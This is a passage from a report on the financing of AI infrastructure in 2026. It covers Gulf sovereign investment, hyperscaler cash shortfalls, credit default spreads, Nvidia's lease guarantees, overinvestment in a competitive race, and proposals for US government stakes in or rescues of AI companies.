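This is less than a fifth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out earlier the same year. The institute trained Falcon on Amazon's cloud, so the state paid for the model but needed an American company for the compute.

Other Emirati models include Jais, from a G42 company, and K2 Think, from a university in Abu Dhabi. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, said the country exports its models so that countries unable to build their own can use them (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). These models may give the UAE influence in those countries, but it still depends on American developers for frontier AI.

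### Oil money, cheap power and American chips

The Gulf states want income that will outlast oil, and AI shares and rented compute could both provide it. The sovereign wealth funds of Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE control more than $4 trillion, according to ServerNews' *Humain из Саудовской Аравии инвестировала $3 млрд в стартап xAI Илона Маска*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg reporting. The funds could pay for more than five years of the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, but only if they sold almost everything else they own.

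They also have energy to sell. American data centre developers can wait years for a grid connection, while in the UAE state-backed companies plan the power plants, the grid and much of the demand together. They are building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project to supply one gigawatt around the clock from 2027, and a gas plant of the same size for data centres. The UAE will need both. At full load, the five-gigawatt campus would use:

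- 5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours ≈ 44 terawatt-hours a year

The whole country used about 173 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the campus would add a quarter to national demand.

Both countries need Washington's permission to fill their data centres, because American companies need an export licence to ship advanced AI chips to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips each. At the power use implied by Humain's order, a gigawatt can run roughly 300,000 to 430,000 chips, depending on the model. Each company's allowance would therefore fill about 80 megawatts, less than half of Stargate UAE's first 200. American operators can apply for their own licences, so Stargate UAE as a whole may be allowed more chips.

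Access to chips also helps explain why the UAE invests in the United States. In return for American technology, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said of the choice of American technology, "We are not hedging," according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The UAE might therefore still make these investments if it expected modest returns.

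AI developers need the money. Anthropic at first refused Gulf investment on moral and national security grounds, then changed its mind, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026).

### Ownership without control

The Gulf states are far from overtaking private investors in yearly spending, but their holdings mean that private totals need a small correction. For example, Stanford HAI's total for 2025 excludes government-backed funds but includes the OpenAI round that MGX joined that year.

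Gulf funds' shares give them very little control over the developers. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that a separate trust can elect and remove most of the board. Humain held only about 0.24% of SpaceX after the merger with xAI. MGX already owned Anthropic shares in June 2026, when the US government made the company withdraw its two best models, but those shares gave MGX no way to stop the order. A Gulf fund's best source of influence is probably its ability to refuse to invest in the next funding round, which matters more when few others are willing to invest.

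The Gulf states have more power over data centres than over AI companies. MGX expects the companies in its portfolio to have contracts for more than eight gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, eight times the size of Stargate UAE, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). An owner can choose its tenants and decide whether to expand, but once it has leased out a site, the tenant decides what to run there. A government could also cut off electricity to a site in its own country or seize the building, though the United States could then refuse to license replacement chips.

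The state's share of the risk depends on the asset. A fund that owns 1% of a developer bears little of the loss if the company fails. The Saudi state carries much more of the risk at Humain, where it is the main owner and a lender.

In October 2026 MGX's board discussed selling some of its holdings to return cash to its investors, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026). A government that held these assets mainly to steer AI development would be less willing to sell.

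## Equity stakes and a possible rescue of American AI companies

The US government owns shares in dozens of private companies, but not in the leading AI developers. In 2026 politicians and executives discussed whether it might acquire shares in them, either while they were worth a great deal or in a rescue if they ran out of money. A shortage of money looked less remote by the third quarter, when the largest builders of data centres were spending more cash than they earned.

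### Spending more than they earn

Amazon accounted for most of the hyperscalers' negative free cash flow in the third quarter. According to Finance.ua, Amazon's free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion, Alphabet's minus $9.1 billion and Meta's minus $2.1 billion. It was Meta's first negative quarter since it went public in 2012. Microsoft's free cash flow was positive, at $18.6 billion. Over the twelve months to September, Amazon (2026) reported an outflow of $42.4 billion, after an inflow of $14.8 billion the year before.

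Reuters also included Oracle and looked at the first nine months of the year. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports its finding that the five companies' businesses generated $542.9 billion of cash, less than their capital expenditure of $556.9 billion. Capital expenditure had last exceeded the cash they generated in 2011. The companies also paid shareholders $50.6 billion, which had to come from reserves, borrowing or share sales.

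The four hyperscalers are losing cash because their capital expenditure doubled, while the cash their businesses generated rose by 29%. Amazon's cloud sales grew 39% in the third quarter, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet also ended the quarter with $265 billion in cash and securities. The four companies could stop the outflow by building less, but not immediately. Large technology companies have signed $904 billion of leases that have not started yet and made $1.52 trillion of purchase commitments, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Has Become a Banker to the AI Boom*.

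Oracle has less room to fund its spending from its own cash. Its capital expenditure in the fiscal year that ended in May was $55.7 billion, or 174% of the $32 billion in cash its business generated (Khaleej Times, *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure*, 2026). It planned to raise $45 billion to $50 billion from lenders and investors.

Bonds cover much of the shortfall. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI, But Its Cash Flow Is Now* (2026), citing Binance Research, puts issuance of AI-related US dollar bonds at about $419 billion by mid-October, around 90% more than in all of 2025.

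### What lenders charge

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to repay. Its price, the spread, is the yearly premium in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). On 15 October, Westbrook's *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reported a record spread of 288 basis points for Oracle, or $2.88 a year to insure $100 of its bonds. The spread had been below 80 a year earlier, according to the German market report *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. By 25 November it was 356.

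CoreWeave was in much worse shape. It is the best-known "neocloud", a company that specialises in renting out AI computing, and it has borrowed heavily to buy chips. Its spread reached 1,314 basis points on 25 November, and a spread above 1,000 usually means the borrower is in distress.

A spread can be turned into a rough chance of default. Investors often assume that lenders to a failed company recover 40% of their money, so the insurer loses 60%. The yearly premium divided by that loss gives the yearly chance of default:

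- 13.14% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 22% a year for CoreWeave
- Chance of surviving five years: e^(−0.22 × 5) ≈ 33%, so the chance of default is about 67%

This is close to the 68% that Reuters derived, according to *KI-Schulden* (2026), which also lists the spreads shown in the table. The last column shows the results of the same method for each company.

| Borrower | Spread in late November 2026 | Implied chance of default within five years |
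|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 94 | 8% |
| Oracle | 356 | 26% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | 501 | 34% |
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | 67% |

The true chances are probably lower, because sellers of insurance want a profit for taking the risk. Few people trade these contracts, so a handful of deals can also move the price. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

High spreads hurt a company mainly when it has to borrow again. CoreWeave owed $46.9 billion at the end of September and paid $846 million of interest in the third quarter, or about 7.2% a year. Buyers of its bonds due in 2031 were getting a yield of 17.9% in late November. About $10.6 billion of its debt comes due by the end of 2027. If CoreWeave replaced all of that at the new rate, it would pay:

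- $10.6 billion × (17.9% − 7.2%) ≈ $1.1 billion more interest a year

That would add about a third to its interest bill, before it borrowed for new data centres. Loans secured on its chips might cost less.

CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, argues that the market has misunderstood the company, because its customers' orders more than cover its debts. UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps* reports an estimate by Deutsche Bank that the orders exceed $100 billion, about two-thirds of them from customers with good credit ratings. But CoreWeave must finish the data centres before those customers pay, and analysts expect it to spend about $50 billion a year on the centres from 2027.

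The research firm Gartner is more pessimistic about the whole group and thinks that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently. According to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*, Gartner expects data centre operators to need $8.5 trillion to cover their costs through 2030, when total AI revenue would reach only $3.6 trillion.

### Nvidia as guarantor

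Lenders have kept financing weaker companies partly because Nvidia has promised to cover some of the losses. In August 2026 it guaranteed leases at a large data centre campus in Ohio, where SB Energy will own the buildings and OpenAI will rent them for 20 years. If OpenAI stops paying, SB Energy can find another tenant or sell the building, and Nvidia makes up any shortfall below a guaranteed minimum (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee for OpenAI*). For example, if the guaranteed minimum for a building were $10 billion and a new tenant were worth $6 billion, Nvidia would pay $4 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, but a bankrupt OpenAI might not be able to.

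This agreement caps Nvidia's total payments at $105 billion. The guarantee for each building starts only when the building is ready for use, the first in 2028, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent. Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) puts Nvidia's maximum exposure under all its infrastructure guarantees at $118 billion by the end of October. Besides the $105 billion, that total included $9.5 billion for power and computer systems and $3.5 billion for neoclouds' leases. Nvidia had not yet paid anything under its guarantees, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026).

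These promises do privately what a state loan guarantee would do. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* explained them by saying that many AI companies are growing faster than their "balance sheets and long-term credit profiles can support". A treasury might give much the same reason for guaranteeing loans to a strategic industry.

But Nvidia has a reason that a treasury lacks, because the campus will use its chips. The company expects $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue from each generation of chips at the Ohio site, and it keeps about 75% of its revenue after production costs:

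- $150 billion to $200 billion × 75% ≈ $113 billion to $150 billion

One full generation of sales would therefore earn Nvidia more than the guarantee could cost it. That might not hold if OpenAI defaulted before buying the chips. OpenAI would be most likely to default in a general slump, when Nvidia's other customers were cutting their orders too. Governments also lose revenue in a slump, but they can usually borrow far more easily than a company whose main market has collapsed.

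Nvidia may not keep doing this. It had also offered up to $125 billion of support for financing deals with Wall Street firms. In the dot-com boom, the telecom equipment maker Lucent lent to weak customers and guaranteed their loans, with disastrous results. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that Nvidia would be more selective and that customers could lose their guarantees if they missed deadlines. Jensen Huang, who had made most of these deals, returned as chief executive later that month, so the stricter approach may not last. If Nvidia did withdraw, weaker companies would have to find another guarantor, and the government is one of the few with enough money.

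### Why a race leads to overbuilding

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, gives a reason to think that companies are investing too much in AI, whereas the usual case for public money is that they invest too little. It models AI companies as competing for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue.

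A simplified example shows how such a race works. Suppose four companies will share $1,000 billion of future income in proportion to what each invests. Each invests $100 billion and expects a quarter of the income, or $250 billion. Then one of them raises its investment to $150 billion. Its income becomes:

- $150 billion ÷ $450 billion × $1,000 billion ≈ $333 billion

The company has spent another $50 billion to gain $83 billion, all of it from its rivals. The rivals have the same reason to spend more, and once they do, each company is back to a quarter of the income and has spent $50 billion more. Each company can profit by raising its investment until all four have invested $187.5 billion, or $750 billion together, although the income they share has not grown.

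Real data centres also create value, because more computing lets people use more AI. The efficient level of investment is therefore well above zero, and overinvestment is whatever companies add to it to take business from one another. Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with companies' accounts and published deals. In the cautious version, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. Where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra sales, the figure rises to about three times, because new capacity mainly moves customers from one company to another.

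If those ratios applied to the four hyperscalers' $730 billion for 2026, the efficient amount would be:

- $730 billion ÷ 1.5 ≈ $487 billion, so $243 billion would be excess
- $730 billion ÷ 3 ≈ $243 billion, so $487 billion would be excess

The paper then adds debt to its analysis. Companies rush to invest because a head start helps them win, and many borrow to do it. If AI earns less than they expected, they have to sell assets to repay their lenders. AI hardware has few other uses, so the likely buyers are other AI companies, which are also short of money. Hardware prices fall sharply, and the companies with the most debt lose the most. A larger boom leaves more hardware to sell, so the bust is deeper.

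Failure can also spread, because companies in the industry own shares in one another and depend on one another's orders. When one company fails, a supplier that invested in it loses both a customer and an investment. The International Monetary Fund counted 14 deals since 2023 that create such ties, with about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt linked to $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

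The estimates assume that a few companies will win most of the market. If several developers ended up with similar models and similar shares, none would gain the dominant position they had invested to win, and their losses could be larger. The boom could still pay off if AI raised productivity a great deal. According to Fortune (2026), the Bank for International Settlements accepts studies showing time savings of 20% to 50% on individual tasks. Google says it cannot meet demand for its data centres, which also suggests that buyers want the computing at present prices, though some of them are AI developers spending investors' money.

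If the model is roughly right, underinvestment is a poor reason for governments to pay for data centres during the boom, though the case for research grants still holds. Public money for data centres would add to total investment that is already too high, or would replace money that companies would have spent anyway.

After a bust, lenders who had just lost money might refuse to finance even good projects, and half-finished data centres could stand idle because nobody would buy them. The government would then have a new reason to provide capital. It would also need a reason to hurry, as it had when it financed war factories in the 1940s. Competition with China could be that reason, since officials might not want to wait several years for private investors to return.

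### What the government already owns

The Trump administration has taken stakes in companies unusually fast for peacetime. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted about 20 in June 2026 and 41 by the end of the year, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The count includes warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, and "golden shares", which carry special powers such as a veto. The table lists some of the stakes.

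| Company | What the government gave | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| Intel, chipmaker | Up to $8.9 billion | About 10% of the company |
| MP Materials, rare earth magnets | $400 million | Preferred stock and a ten-year warrant |
| Trilogy Metals, mineral exploration | $35.6 million | 10% |
| Lithium Americas, mining | Later repayment of a federal loan | Warrants for 5% |
| GlobalFoundries, chipmaker | Agreement with the Commerce Department | About 2% |
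| U.S. Steel | No purchase price reported | Golden share with a veto over some decisions |

Only some of these deals put new money into a company. Intel said in August 2025 that the government was paying for its shares with awards Intel had already won, so the deal mostly turned a grant into a share purchase. Lithium Americas got more time to repay its loan. In February 2026, CSIS put the government's total commitments at about $10 billion, most of it for Intel. That equals about 0.03% of GDP, or five days of the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure.

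CSIS thought such stakes could help secure supplies of chips and minerals but warned that they could also lead to cronyism or prop up weak companies. Tad DeHaven, a policy analyst at Cato, objects that the government is supposed to be a neutral referee among companies but now owns part of some of them. It could favour those companies when it awards contracts or decides on permits.

DeHaven also points out that the administration has taken these equity stakes without a vote in Congress. When the government bought shares in hundreds of banks during the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had passed a law for the purpose. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes in 2027.

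### Shares in the AI companies

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He described it as making them "a partnership in this revolution". Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately suggested a government stake to officials months earlier. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the gains from AI. In July Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that the company had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares.

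At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth:

- 5% × $1.25 trillion ≈ $63 billion

That is more than six times everything the government had committed to equity deals by February. But a gift of shares would give OpenAI no cash to buy chips. It would make the government richer and existing shareholders slightly poorer. OpenAI might still gain, because a government that owned 5% of the company would lose money if its rules hurt the company.

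On 2 June, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would require the largest AI companies to transfer 50% of their equity to a public fund. They would do this once, in shares rather than cash. According to the Congressional Research Service, a seven-person commission would oversee the fund, which would have votes and seats on the companies' boards and pay out money to the public as it grew. Companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional, probably by arguing that it takes private property without compensation.

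The transfer would be enormous on paper. Using OpenAI's November valuation and Anthropic's $1.74 trillion at the close of its first trading day:

- ($1.25 trillion + $1.74 trillion) × 50% ≈ $1.5 trillion

This equals about two years of the hyperscalers' capital expenditure, but the government would not have paid for any data centres. The bill would give the state a great deal of ownership and control without changing yearly investment.

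It could affect spending later, because AI developers keep selling new shares to raise money. A fund that owned half of a company would have to buy half of every new issue to keep its share. Keeping pace with the $237 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised between January and May 2026 would have cost the fund:

- $237 billion × 50% ≈ $119 billion

That is almost as much as the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be in 2026. If the fund did not buy, its stake would gradually shrink. Private investors might also invest less, since a government that has taken half of a company's shares once could do it again.

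David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, attacked the proposal because he thought nationalising AI would speed up the "corporate-government fusion" already under way, and he warned of Chinese-style social control. Trump nevertheless supported the idea of government stakes later the same day. Alex Karp, chief executive of the military software company Palantir, believes that supporters of nationalisation have the momentum. He said he had been warning other executives about it for six months, and he blamed companies that boast of replacing workers with AI, because such claims anger the public.

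Lichtenberg objects on financial grounds, calling a stake in companies that lose tens of billions of dollars "a bailout in a blazer". OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and xAI lost $6.4 billion from its operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. Buying new shares would amount to a bailout, because the government's cash would cover the losses. Receiving shares for free would not, since shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts, but owning part of a struggling developer would make it harder for the government to refuse a request for money.

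Nvidia is a different case because it does not need the government's money. It had $43.8 billion of free cash flow in a single quarter. If the government bought existing shares on the stock market, the cash would go to the shareholders who sold them rather than to Nvidia. Trump said on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in the chipmaker but was concerned about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. A later report said he was considering a stake. He personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, though the White House says that outside institutions manage his investments.

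### For and against a rescue

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should wait for the companies to fail. They reason that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses most of its value within months, when a newer one appears. The best models are similar, which keeps prices low, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. The companies may therefore never make a lasting profit, although many people value what they produce.

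If investors reached the same conclusion, Schneier and Sanders would divide each company in two. The researchers would join a public laboratory similar to the national laboratories and supervised by Congress. Local or regional public bodies would run the data centres like water or electricity utilities. The developers would no longer train several similar models at once, and a public laboratory would have no reason to build a model that favours advertisers. Shareholders and executives would get no generous settlement, and researchers' pay would fall to civil service levels.

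The argument for a rescue has become less urgent since August. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of well over $1 trillion, so investors have not rejected the company. There is more evidence of distress at companies that borrow to build data centres, such as CoreWeave, than at the two developers that Schneier and Sanders wanted to save.

Schneier and Sanders's case also has an internal difficulty. If open models are almost as good and cost nothing, the public would lose little when OpenAI or Anthropic disappeared, and the government could run an open model on rented computers. But if the two companies have something that nobody else can supply, investors are less likely to abandon them. Schneier and Sanders could answer that the staff matter because they keep producing new models. But civil service pay would probably drive many of those people away, and the two writers accept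 that dissatisfied employees can leave.

Critics of bailouts want lenders and investors to take the loss. Daniel Horowitz, a conservative podcast host, fears that the government is drifting towards the "too big to fail" policy of 2008, with competition against China as the excuse. His main argument is that each time Washington calls a company indispensable, lenders have more reason to expect a rescue and less reason to check whether the company can repay them, which makes any later crash larger.

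Horowitz adds that this boom will leave less behind than the dot-com boom, which left fibre-optic networks that people used for decades. AI chips lose their value within years. This weakens the case for spending public money to preserve them, although the buildings and power connections last much longer. A government that did want to save the computing capacity would have to act fast, because a three-year bankruptcy would use up about half the servers' life.

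The two sides agree that shareholders deserve no protection. Bankruptcy can already provide much of what Schneier and Sanders want to preserve, since a court can keep a data centre running while lenders take it over from its owners. Public money becomes hard to avoid only if nobody will pay the running costs, or if one failure threatens banks and pension funds that have nothing to do with AI. Jim Reid, a market strategist, suggested that trouble might spread if, for example, a rating agency downgraded Oracle's debt, because investors whose rules allow only safer bonds might have to sell their Oracle bonds all at once.

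### What a rescue would cost

The cost depends on whom the government rescues. The table gives rough amounts for five kinds of rescue and compares each with the hyperscalers' $730 billion.

| What the government would do | Amount | Share of the hyperscalers' 2026 capex |
|---|---|---|
| Cover OpenAI's projected loss for 2026 | $14 billion | 2% |
| Buy all of CoreWeave's debt at 75 cents on the dollar | $35 billion | 5% |
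| Take over all of Nvidia's infrastructure guarantees | up to $118 billion | up to 16% |
| Cover the five largest builders' cash shortfall for a year | $128 billion | 18% |
| Pay for all of the hyperscalers' building for a year | $730 billion | 100% |

The 75 cents is close to the price of CoreWeave's bonds in late November. The $128 billion is four times the $32 billion shortfall that Binance Research calculated for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the third quarter. A rescue would probably require less, because some of these companies have ample reserves and would not need help.

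The government could attempt a small rescue through the Pentagon's lender, the Office of Strategic Capital, if it could argue that a neocloud was a critical technology company. On the market's figures, a guarantee for all of CoreWeave's debt would carry an expected loss of:

- 68% chance of default × 60% loss ≈ 41%
- 41% × $46.9 billion ≈ $19 billion

One neocloud could therefore use up almost all of the $20 billion the office requested to cover losses for fiscal 2027, and a wider rescue would need a new law. Congress can act quickly in a crisis. In 2008 it authorised $700 billion to rescue the banks, close to what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. A Congress investigating the existing stakes would probably insist on stricter terms.

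### Whether a rescue would count as overtaking

A rescue would count as state investment even if it paid for nothing new. If the government bought CoreWeave's debt, for example, the $35 billion would go to the company's current lenders and add nothing to the country's computing capacity.

New spending by the state would exceed private spending only if private spending collapsed. Suppose the government spent $128 billion a year on new data centres. The hyperscalers would have to cut their own investment by more than 80% before the state was ahead. If they cut it to $100 billion, total investment would be:

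- $128 billion + $100 billion = $228 billion, or 31% of the hyperscalers' 2026 total

The state would have overtaken private investors in an industry that was building less than a third as much as before.

A loss of credit alone would probably not put state investment ahead of private investment. In the third quarter the five largest builders generated about $199 billion of cash and spent $230 billion on capital projects. They could have funded about 87% of that spending without outside finance or reserves, even if CoreWeave and other heavily indebted companies had stopped building. The state would overtake them only if they also stopped believing that AI would be profitable. Their cash would shrink if the AI developers that rent their computing failed.

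The state could take on much more of the risk without spending much upfront. If the treasury guaranteed all $419 billion of the AI-related dollar bonds that companies had sold by mid-October, its exposure would be about 1.3% of GDP. Companies as strong as Alphabet probably issued many of those bonds, and their lenders hardly need a guarantee. A guarantee limited to weaker borrowers would be smaller, but the treasury would be much more likely to have to pay.
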